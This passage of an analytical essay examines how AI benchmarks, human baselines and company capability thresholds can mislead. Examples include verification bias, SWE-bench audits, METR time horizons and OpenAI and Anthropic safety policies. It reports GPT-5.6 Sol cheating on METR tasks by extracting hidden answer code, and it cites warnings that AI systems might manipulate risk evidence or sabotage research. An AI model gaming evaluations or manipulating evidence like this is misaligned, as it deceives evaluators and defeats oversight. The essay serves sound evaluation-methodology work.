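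METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the new set of tasks as "nearly saturated." *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that a computer can't score.

Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), that can rise at different rates but never fall, and used the same curve for all 26 AI systems in their data. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. They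 don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is that some 15-minute tasks just have longer instructions than some 5-minute ones. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of METR's recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

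### Novices in a laboratory

For some risks, evaluators measure how much a model helps a person, so the people are part of what is being tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked alone on biology laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity.

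Before any participant attempted a task, Hong and colleagues defined novices as adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A random draw then assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group had search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The trial therefore measured how much models help people who already have internet access, and a comparison with people who had no help at all might show a larger effect.

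The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks, which four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.76), but with only nine successes, the trial couldn't show that the models had no effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

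Other results suggest a modest benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The main analysis included all 153 participants and counted the 25 who left early or attended too rarely as failures. Leaving them out would have changed at least one finding. On one task, the model group led 69% to 55% among all participants, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, it led 80% to 63%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Good attendance isn't the same as success, but people who are doing badly may be more likely to stop coming.

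The trial is weak evidence of how much today's models would help. The newest models in it were released in August 2025, partway through the study. Hong and colleagues expect models to improve, along with the tools built around them and people's skill in using them, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The participants also seem to have had trouble getting the most out of the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis.

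The sample also limits the claim. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates, half were studying biological sciences, and all were within reach of a laboratory near Boston. They may have learned faster than most novices. They also worked alone for an hourly wage, and a determined group with slightly more experience might get more out of the same models.

### Fixing the group before the test

The trial shows the most important fix, which is to define each group by facts that exist before the test, such as training, occupation or hours of practice. A tester can then discover that experts do badly. If no such fact identifies the experts, for example because the best puzzle-solvers have no relevant diploma, the tester can choose people by their scores on one set of puzzles and compare them with the model on another. In the example of the 100 equally able people, the "experts" would then score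 70% on the second set, and the false gap would disappear.

The same split works for tasks. One group of people decides which tasks are solvable, and a new group provides the human baseline. If one person in five can solve a task, the first group of ten would judge it solvable 62% of the time, but the second group would still average 20% on such tasks.

Testers should also report how many people tried, failed, gave up or were excluded, and why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, recruitment and performance, and any differences between their test conditions and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

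Finally, the claim should name the people who were actually tested. This makes for longer sentences, but readers can see what the result covers:

| Short claim | Claim that names the people |
|---|---|
| Humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 | For each game that the designers kept, at least two of ten members of the public in San Francisco completed it |
| The model has a one-hour time horizon | The model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled contractors, new to the project, about an hour when they succeed |
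| AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory | Among 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates, those with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those with only the internet |

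## How answers are scored and errors corrected

Testers also decide which answers count as correct, and they often revise that decision after seeing the results. They may find that an answer key is wrong, that a model broke the rules, or that the test software limited a model's performance. Correcting these problems improves a test, but if testers look for them only when a score is surprising, the corrections will tend to move scores towards what the testers expected.

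### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the issue report and the project's code, and writes a change to the code. The change counts as correct only if it passes automatic tests that the model doesn't see.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least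 59.4% of the 138 problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

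The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is large compared with the best model's 19% failure rate. But that rate covers only problems that were hard for one model, and it gives no estimate for the other 362. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of the faults and partly because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. It didn't use the audit to raise any model's score. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

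### Verification bias

A tester who corrects scores after auditing only one kind of result introduces *verification bias*. The term comes from medicine. If doctors follow up only patients whose scans show a tumour, they will find the false alarms but not the tumours the scans missed.

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items. The tester reviews the 30 failures, finds that 18 of those items are faulty, and removes them, which raises the score to 70 out of 82, or 85%. But nobody has checked the passes. If 14 of them were undeserved, perhaps because the tests were too weak to detect bad answers, the score should be 56 out of 82, or 68%. In that case, reviewing only the failures added 15 points to a score that was already slightly too high.

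Removing failures can never lower a score, so a tester who reviews only failures has decided the direction of the correction in advance.

Auditing only one model's failures also distorts comparisons. Suppose a second model passed 70 of the same 100 items, including 9 of the 18 that the tester removed. Its score becomes 61 out of 82, or 74%. The two models were level before the audit, and now they are 11 points apart. Discarding the items a model failed raises its score, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering, where keeping those items lowers it.

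OpenAI's audit found signs of undeserved passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. That pass depended at least partly on memory, though the solution may also have worked.

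OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. All the leading models it tested could recite the solution or exact details of the description for some problems. This doesn't show how many passes were undeserved, because a model that can recite a solution might have solved the problem without having seen it.

### Three figures for one model

Scorers also have to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the OpenAI model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in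 any other public model it had tested with the same software.

The result depends on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | What "capability" includes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Solving the task within the rules |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Solving the task within the rules, judged only from attempts without detected cheating |
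| Success | Over 270 hours | Getting the result by any means |

An example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times, and solves it honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the task beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, and within it, respectively.

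Each rule for scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success, which may overstate what the model can do. Discarding the attempts can bias the results because they weren't a random selection, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success doesn't measure skill at the tasks themselves, though it is useful to a safety team because a model that can extract hidden answers may be able to get around other restrictions.

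METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol's figure would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6.

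METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement. But if a researcher chose the 11.3-hour figure over the 270-hour one because it fitted the trend, they couldn't use that figure as evidence for the trend.

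### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The test set-up can matter as much as the scoring rule. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, and it affects what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

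The Standard score measures what a model can do when its own notes are its only memory, while the Provider Adapter score measures what it can do with better memory tools. Both are reasonable definitions of capability. A tester who wants to compare models from different companies needs to give them all the same kind of support, but one who wants to find out what a model could do at its best should use the set-up that gets the most out of it.

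Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had published the comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling, which is true only with the Provider Adapter.

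The harness seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that Sol's low scores had already "puzzled" the company's researchers, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. So they turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses long conversations, and the scores tripled.

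This result isn't circular in itself, because changing the settings might have made no difference. Changing them is also a legitimate form of elicitation (bringing out a model's best performance). But the search began because a score was lower than the developer expected, and developers have less reason to look for faults in a score that pleases them. If they investigate only disappointing scores, their published results will be too high on average, as they would be if they audited only failures.

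### When models write the answers

Paying experts to write thousands of reference answers is expensive, so some benchmark makers have models write the answers and mark the responses. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 questions and answers in nine fields of engineering. They tested seven models on about a tenth of these. Three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, marked each response from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer.

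Naser and colleagues discuss the risk of circularity and defend their reference answers mainly by pointing to agreement among models. The three strongest models all scored 4.0 or more on 68.8% of the items. Naser and colleagues infer that the reference answers for those items are sound, since at least one strong model would have disagreed with a wrong answer. These models scored 3.0 or less on only 1.7% of the items, which they treat as an upper limit on the share of reference answers that contain made-up content.

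But models that share an error agree as much as models that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. On 80 of these, the strong models make the same mistake as the reference, perhaps because they all learned it from the same outdated textbook, and the judges give them high marks. On the other 20, they answer correctly and lose marks for contradicting the reference. The check flags only those 20 items, or 2% of the total, although 10% of the reference answers are wrong.

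If *e* is the share of reference answers that are wrong, and *s* is the share of those errors that the strong models repeat, the check flags

*e* × (1 − *s*)

A flagged share of 1.7% would mean that 1.7% of the reference answers are wrong if the strong models repeat none of the errors, 3.4% if they repeat half, and 17% if they repeat nine in ten. These figures assume that judges always mark down a correct response that contradicts the reference answer, and that strong models never score badly for other reasons.

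Nobody has measured *s* for this benchmark. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* found that models from different companies tend to fail on some of the same questions, so *s* is unlikely to be zero. The models here are also more closely related than their number suggests. GPT-5 Mini wrote the answers, GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the judges, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, 4.48.

A model gains marks by repeating GPT-5 Mini's mistakes in the reference answers and loses marks by avoiding them. Naser and colleagues argue that these errors affect all models equally and so don't distort the ranking, but that would be true only if every model were equally likely to repeat them, and GPT-5 Mini's relatives are probably the most likely to. GPT-5 may well be the best of the seven models, but the test can't show how much of its lead comes from repeating these errors.

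The paper also uses the strong models' high scores as evidence both that the reference answers are right and that the models are near expert level. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the answers, which would remove this circularity.

### Two benchmarks with better safeguards

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand computer science papers, using questions reviewers asked before publication and the replies from each paper's authors. Models did much of the rewriting that turned these exchanges into test items. But in the validation and test sets, people made 65.5% of the revisions to answers and checked the answers against the final paper. The papers' authors could still be wrong, and they were defending their own work, but the content of the answers didn't come from a model.

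Chen and colleagues also used human judgement to choose their judges. People compared pairs of responses to 300 questions without knowing which models had written them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 agreed most closely with these people and became the judges. In the main ranking, GPT-5 came first and Gemini 2.5, from the same family as the other judge, came second.

The human comparisons give some reassurance about this, since the judges' overall ranking of models correlated with the human ranking at about 0.92. Agreement on individual pairs was much weaker, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The people who prepared the items saw two model-written drafts of each one, which may have influenced what they accepted.

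*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about series of measurements, such as heart traces and share prices. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a short program for each type of question, and the program calculates the correct answer from the data or takes it from an existing label. Another model checks only that the question is relevant, unambiguous and impossible to answer without the data. Gwiazda and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of the test because an Anthropic model wrote the programs.

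A calculated answer can still be arbitrary. One example program rates the trend in a share price using a formula with fixed weights. A share that rises on 55% of days, has runs averaging two days and gains 20% overall scores 0.64. A strong trend needs at least 0.70, so the program answers that the trend shows signs of weakness. A model that calls the trend strong gets no mark, even though it was never given the formula.

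Gwiazda and colleagues also discard a question type if GPT-4o-mini does better than the stronger GPT-4o on three sample questions. They reason that such a question type is probably flawed, but the rule biases the results toward the expected ranking. Suppose the two models were equally good, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. GPT-4o-mini would do better by luck on about 34% of question types, and the rule would remove them. On the sample questions that remained, GPT-4o would lead by about 24 percentage points.

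In this example the lead would vanish on new questions, but it would persist if some of the discarded question types really suited the weaker model. Gwiazda and colleagues say the rule doesn't affect the ranking of other models, but GPT-4o is one of the models they ranked. Their finding that GPT-5 beats GPT-4o on all five datasets is more reliable, because the rule didn't use GPT-5 and could only have helped GPT-4o.

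RPC-Bench has the better source of answers for questions that need judgement, while TimeSeriesExamAgent does more to keep models related to the question-writing model out of the ranking. A benchmark could combine the two approaches.

### Repairs

Avoiding verification bias doesn't have to take more work. In the example with 100 items, the tester reviewed all 30 failures. Suppose they had instead reviewed 10 random failures and 20 random passes, and found 6 faulty failures and 4 undeserved passes. Scaled up, those counts become 18 of the 30 failures and 14 of the 70 passes, which gives the correct figure of 68%.

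Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Finding 4 undeserved passes in a sample of 20 is consistent with about 4 to 31 among all 70 passes, so the score could be between 48% and 80% even if the 18 is exact. But that whole range is below the 85% the tester got by reviewing only the failures.

Reviewers also shouldn't know which items the model passed. OpenAI's audit covered only problems that o3 had struggled with, so reviewers who knew how the set was chosen had a reason to expect faults.

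Testers can settle many rules before the test, including which harness to use, what counts as cheating and how to score it, and when to remove an item. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, so nobody can say it chose the 11.3-hour figure to suit its expectations. Testers will still find faults they didn't foresee. They can then write a new rule, apply it to every model, and publish the old scores beside the new ones.

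A rule fixed in advance may still be only one of several reasonable rules, in which case testers should publish the result under each. A rule is defensible if someone could argue for it without knowing the results. For the example with 100 items, there are at least three:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Remove the 18 faulty failures and count the 14 undeserved passes as failures | 56 of 82 (68%) |
| Mark all 100 answers again by hand, assuming the 18 turn out to be correct | 74 of 100 (74%) |
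| Remove all 32 items with faults | 56 of 68 (82%) |

The table omits the 85% figure because nobody could justify correcting the failures but not the passes. If a conclusion holds at both 68% and 82%, the choice of rule doesn't affect it. If it holds only at 82%, readers need to know that it depends on leaving out items the model passed undeservedly.

To check reference answers, people with the relevant expertise should solve each question before they see the reference answer or any model's response, since a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept. This method could also replace the ERI benchmark's 1.7% limit with a sounder one. If engineers independently solved 175 randomly chosen questions and found no errors in the reference answers, Naser and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of the answers contain errors that such engineers would notice.

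## Where the capability threshold is set

Even a sound test gives only a score, such as 48% of questions answered correctly. Somebody has to decide which score means a model is dangerous, and AI companies mostly decide this themselves. Two of their published policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describe capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or filters that block dangerous requests.

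### From a feared harm to a cut score

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company starts from severe harms and works out scenarios in which they might happen. The later steps appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of that model. For biological weapons, the chain has five links, and each needs a judgement:

1. **The harm.** OpenAI fears an attack with a biological weapon. It puts biology ahead of chemistry because it judges that biological threats could be more severe.
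2. **The capability.** The model could give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat. This assumes who the attackers would be, and a policy aimed at state weapons programmes would name a different capability.
3. **The obstacle.** OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main things stopping novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and know-how that people learn by doing.
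4. **The test.** One of four tests has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI has to assume that answering them resembles helping someone at a laboratory bench.
5. **The cut score.** OpenAI uses 31%. Among 36 virology experts who took the test, the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded and treated as the 80th.

OpenAI could have set the cut score below 31%, since the experts averaged 22.1%, but Astra scored 55.8% and would have exceeded either threshold. A mistake at the third link would matter more. If novices mainly fail because they can't get the materials, a high troubleshooting score is weak evidence of danger, however carefully OpenAI chose the cut score. Even if each of the five judgements had an independent 80% chance of being right, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were right.

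### Four kinds of threshold

A policy can set its threshold at different points along this chain, or outside it:

| Kind | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The AI Act's figure for training computation | Developers can forecast it before training | It doesn't identify any particular danger |
| Risk | No release may add more than one chance in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people (invented) | It names what people care about | Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably |
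| Capability | The model can break into well-protected systems by itself | Testers can check it before release | Its link to actual harm is indirect |
| Outcome | AI progress has doubled its former pace | It concerns a real effect | The effect may come too late to prevent, or have another cause |

A model reaches OpenAI's highest cybersecurity capability threshold, called Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to discover and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system has extra protections. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when told only the broad goal.

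Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, if the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Important words in both companies' thresholds are vague. A tester can't tell whether three systems count as "many", or how much help is enough to count as "significantly" helping.

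Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out harmful sabotage. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, so testing only new models would miss the change.

### Thresholds defined by their safeguards

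Suppose a policy defines the "critical level" as the level at which a model needs strict safeguards, and then requires strict safeguards at the critical level. Staff could apply the safeguards to every model or to none and still follow the policy.

Anthropic's policy introduces its capability thresholds as the ones that "would call for heightened mitigations". That definition would be circular on its own, but the policy also describes abilities that testers could find or fail to find in a model. Staff could still make the thresholds circular by reading "significantly help" as "help enough to need safeguards".

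The same mistake can happen after a company decides to apply safeguards. A company that is unsure about a model's capability may apply them as a precaution and label the model "High capability". Anyone who later cites the label as evidence that the model can help novices make weapons is inferring the capability from the safeguards. The company needs to state with the label whether testers found the capability or the company only assumed it.

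### A cut score just out of reach

A company can also keep a model below a threshold by choosing the cut score after seeing the result. Suppose its model scores 58 and the company then sets the cut at 60. The next model scores 64, so the company decides the test was too easy and moves the cut to 66. It can truthfully report that no model has reached the threshold, but it would have reported this however capable the models were.

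OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold in biology show how hard it is for outsiders to check for this. In each of the four tests, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. For three of them, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of the cut score on all four. On a test about how well altered virus shells package, the cut score was 0.600, Astra scored 0.528, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. On a test about changes to a human protein, the cut score was 0.60, and Astra's best result was 0.40.

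Astra was so far below some of these cuts that OpenAI is unlikely to have placed them just above its models. The 0.600 cut is closer to Astra's score, and a slightly lower one would have changed the result. Readers could rule out a cut fitted to the scores if companies published when and why they set it, and whether the people who set it had seen any model's score.

Replacing tests can raise a cut score less visibly. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its biology tests for the lower High threshold because models may have saturated them. But a saturated test can still show that models have passed a fixed level. A company that replaces a test its models pass with a harder one for the same threshold should explain why the earlier pass no longer counts. OpenAI has not used saturation to lower Astra's rating, which remains High.

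### A baseline that moves

Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is often measured against "existing tools". If those tools include last year's AI model, the baseline rises with every release.

Suppose a company measures how often novices complete a dangerous task with each of five generations of its model. Its policy requires new safeguards when a model at least doubles the success rate:

| Generation | Success rate | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the first model |
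|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | |
| 2 | 7% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 10% | 1.43 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 14% | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 20% | 1.43 times | 4 times |

If the company compares each model with the one before it, the rule never applies, because no single release doubles novices' success rate at the task. Yet the rate has risen from 50 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000. If the company instead uses the first model as a fixed baseline, the rule applies at the third generation.

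More generally, if each generation multiplies the success rate by *g*, and the company compares a model with the one *k* generations earlier, the measured uplift is

*g*ᵏ

With *g* at 1.4 and *k* at 1, this stays at 1.4. The result also depends on how often the company releases models. A jump from 5% to 10% in one release would trigger the rule, but releasing a 7% model in between would avoid triggering it.

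Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on new types of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later models can't raise the baseline.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. By 2030, testers may be unable to run a 2023 model, and their volunteers will have learned from newer ones. Testers could instead use internet access without AI as the baseline, as the biology trial described earlier did, but web pages increasingly contain text written by newer models.

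A fixed baseline also can't show how much difference one release makes. If anyone can already download the 14% model in the table, releasing the 20% model adds 6 percentage points, even though the increase from the first model is 15. The smaller figure is useful for deciding about one release. But if every company relies on it alone, each can point to its rivals' last model and call its own contribution small. Publishing both figures would let readers see the total increase as well.

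### "Cannot rule out" in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. As a precaution, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for High models, but already during development for Critical ones.

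Whether a company "cannot rule out" a capability depends on how much it has tested the model as well as on the model itself, so a company that runs few tests can rule out very little. Suppose a model tries to break into a certain kind of system 20 times and always fails. Testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row.

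Requiring a company to apply safeguards until it has ruled out a danger can be a useful incentive to test thoroughly, since a company that needs safeguards only after finding the danger has a reason not to look for it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the precaution with a finding that Astra met the threshold. The evidence was of several kinds:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that.
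- OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. The operating system took up to 12 hours.
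- Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The expert-led attacks are the strongest evidence, because Astra found and used new flaws in widely used, hardened products. But they cover one browser and one operating system, while the first route to Critical requires "many" systems and exploits of every severity. OpenAI had to judge that two successes, together with the other results, showed a general ability. Astra's failures on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests count against that judgment, though Irregular may use a stricter standard of "hardened" than OpenAI does.

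Someone else could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra was only close to Critical. OpenAI's choice still makes sense as a safety decision, because leaving out necessary safeguards could allow serious attacks, which would be worse than the delay and inconvenience of applying them unnecessarily. The decision is also informative because it went against the company's commercial interest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, had called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high" and the High one vague. Less than a year and a half after publishing that version, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

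### "High" as a precaution in biology

OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, on weaker evidence. Astra took four tests of the laboratory skills that novices are thought to lack. Models sometimes refuse dangerous questions that they could answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success:

| Test | Cut score | Basis of the cut | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
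|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 36 experts, about the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 19 scientists, 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 12 scientists, 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passes. The third is a pass only if refusals count as correct answers, and Astra might have answered some of those questions wrongly. Without that adjustment, Astra passes two tests and fails two. The adjusted score is an upper limit, which is appropriate for a precaution but would overstate Astra's skill if read as a measurement.

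The cut scores are also imprecise, because with 12 scientists the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. The tests compare the model with experts answering questions, whereas the threshold concerns novices making weapons. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. Until then, "High" means OpenAI considers the test results worrying enough to apply the safeguards.

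### Anthropic and the speed of research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that automate research, including research on AI itself. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A company also meets it if AI progress reaches double its former rate and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

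Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. A doubled year would therefore require a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive might achieve far less, because progress also depends on things like the supply of computing power.

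Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This baseline doesn't rise automatically with each release, but someone must decide when AI's help became significant. Suppose progress on some capability index ran at 10 points a year until 2024, 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. If AI's help was already significant in 2025, the baseline is 10 and the 2026 pace is more than double that. If it wasn't, and 2025 included three generations of models, the baseline is 15 and the threshold is twice that, or 30, which the 2026 pace doesn't reach.

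Anthropic's recent decisions have relied heavily on judgement. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold. It acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

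Anthropic again found that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had not crossed the research threshold. It said the model's research ability was comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5 and that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The second reason is stronger, because if a company clears each model for being similar to the last, small steps can add up unnoticed, as they did with the 5% to 20% series. On weapons, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help with known types but not new ones.

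*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold after all, and announced this in a filing for its planned share sale. The company said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had reported that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain.

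As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. Using a forecast helps because a company that waits for a full year of doubled progress will add its safeguards a year late. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a test score, so they have to rely on the company's word.

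### Models that rate their own work

A company could ask its employees how far AI has automated its research, but that takes a lot of their time. It could instead have one of its own models read the project records and decide which projects AI had led. This would take much less of employees' time, but the rating would then depend on the model that produced it.

Suppose the spring model reads 100 project records and credits AI with leading 20. The autumn model reads 100 records of the same kind of work and credits AI with leading 30, because it gives more credit for routine coding. The company reports that automation has grown by half in six months, although only the rater changed. A new model could also give less credit and hide real growth.

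The company can check for this by having the autumn model reread the spring records. If it also attributes 30 of those projects to AI, the apparent growth disappears. People should also rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings. Neither check would catch every shared mistake, but the model's ratings would no longer be the only evidence of their own accuracy.

A more serious problem arises if a model has reason to hide what it can do. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, and it recommends very high standards of proof at that point. The models' ratings are therefore least trustworthy in the situation the research threshold is meant to detect.

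### How exam boards set a pass mark

Exam boards have long had to decide what score shows that a candidate is good enough. In the *Angoff method*, experts estimate how a borderline candidate would do, someone who is only just competent. It works as follows:

1. The experts agree on a description of the borderline candidate.
2. For each question, each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
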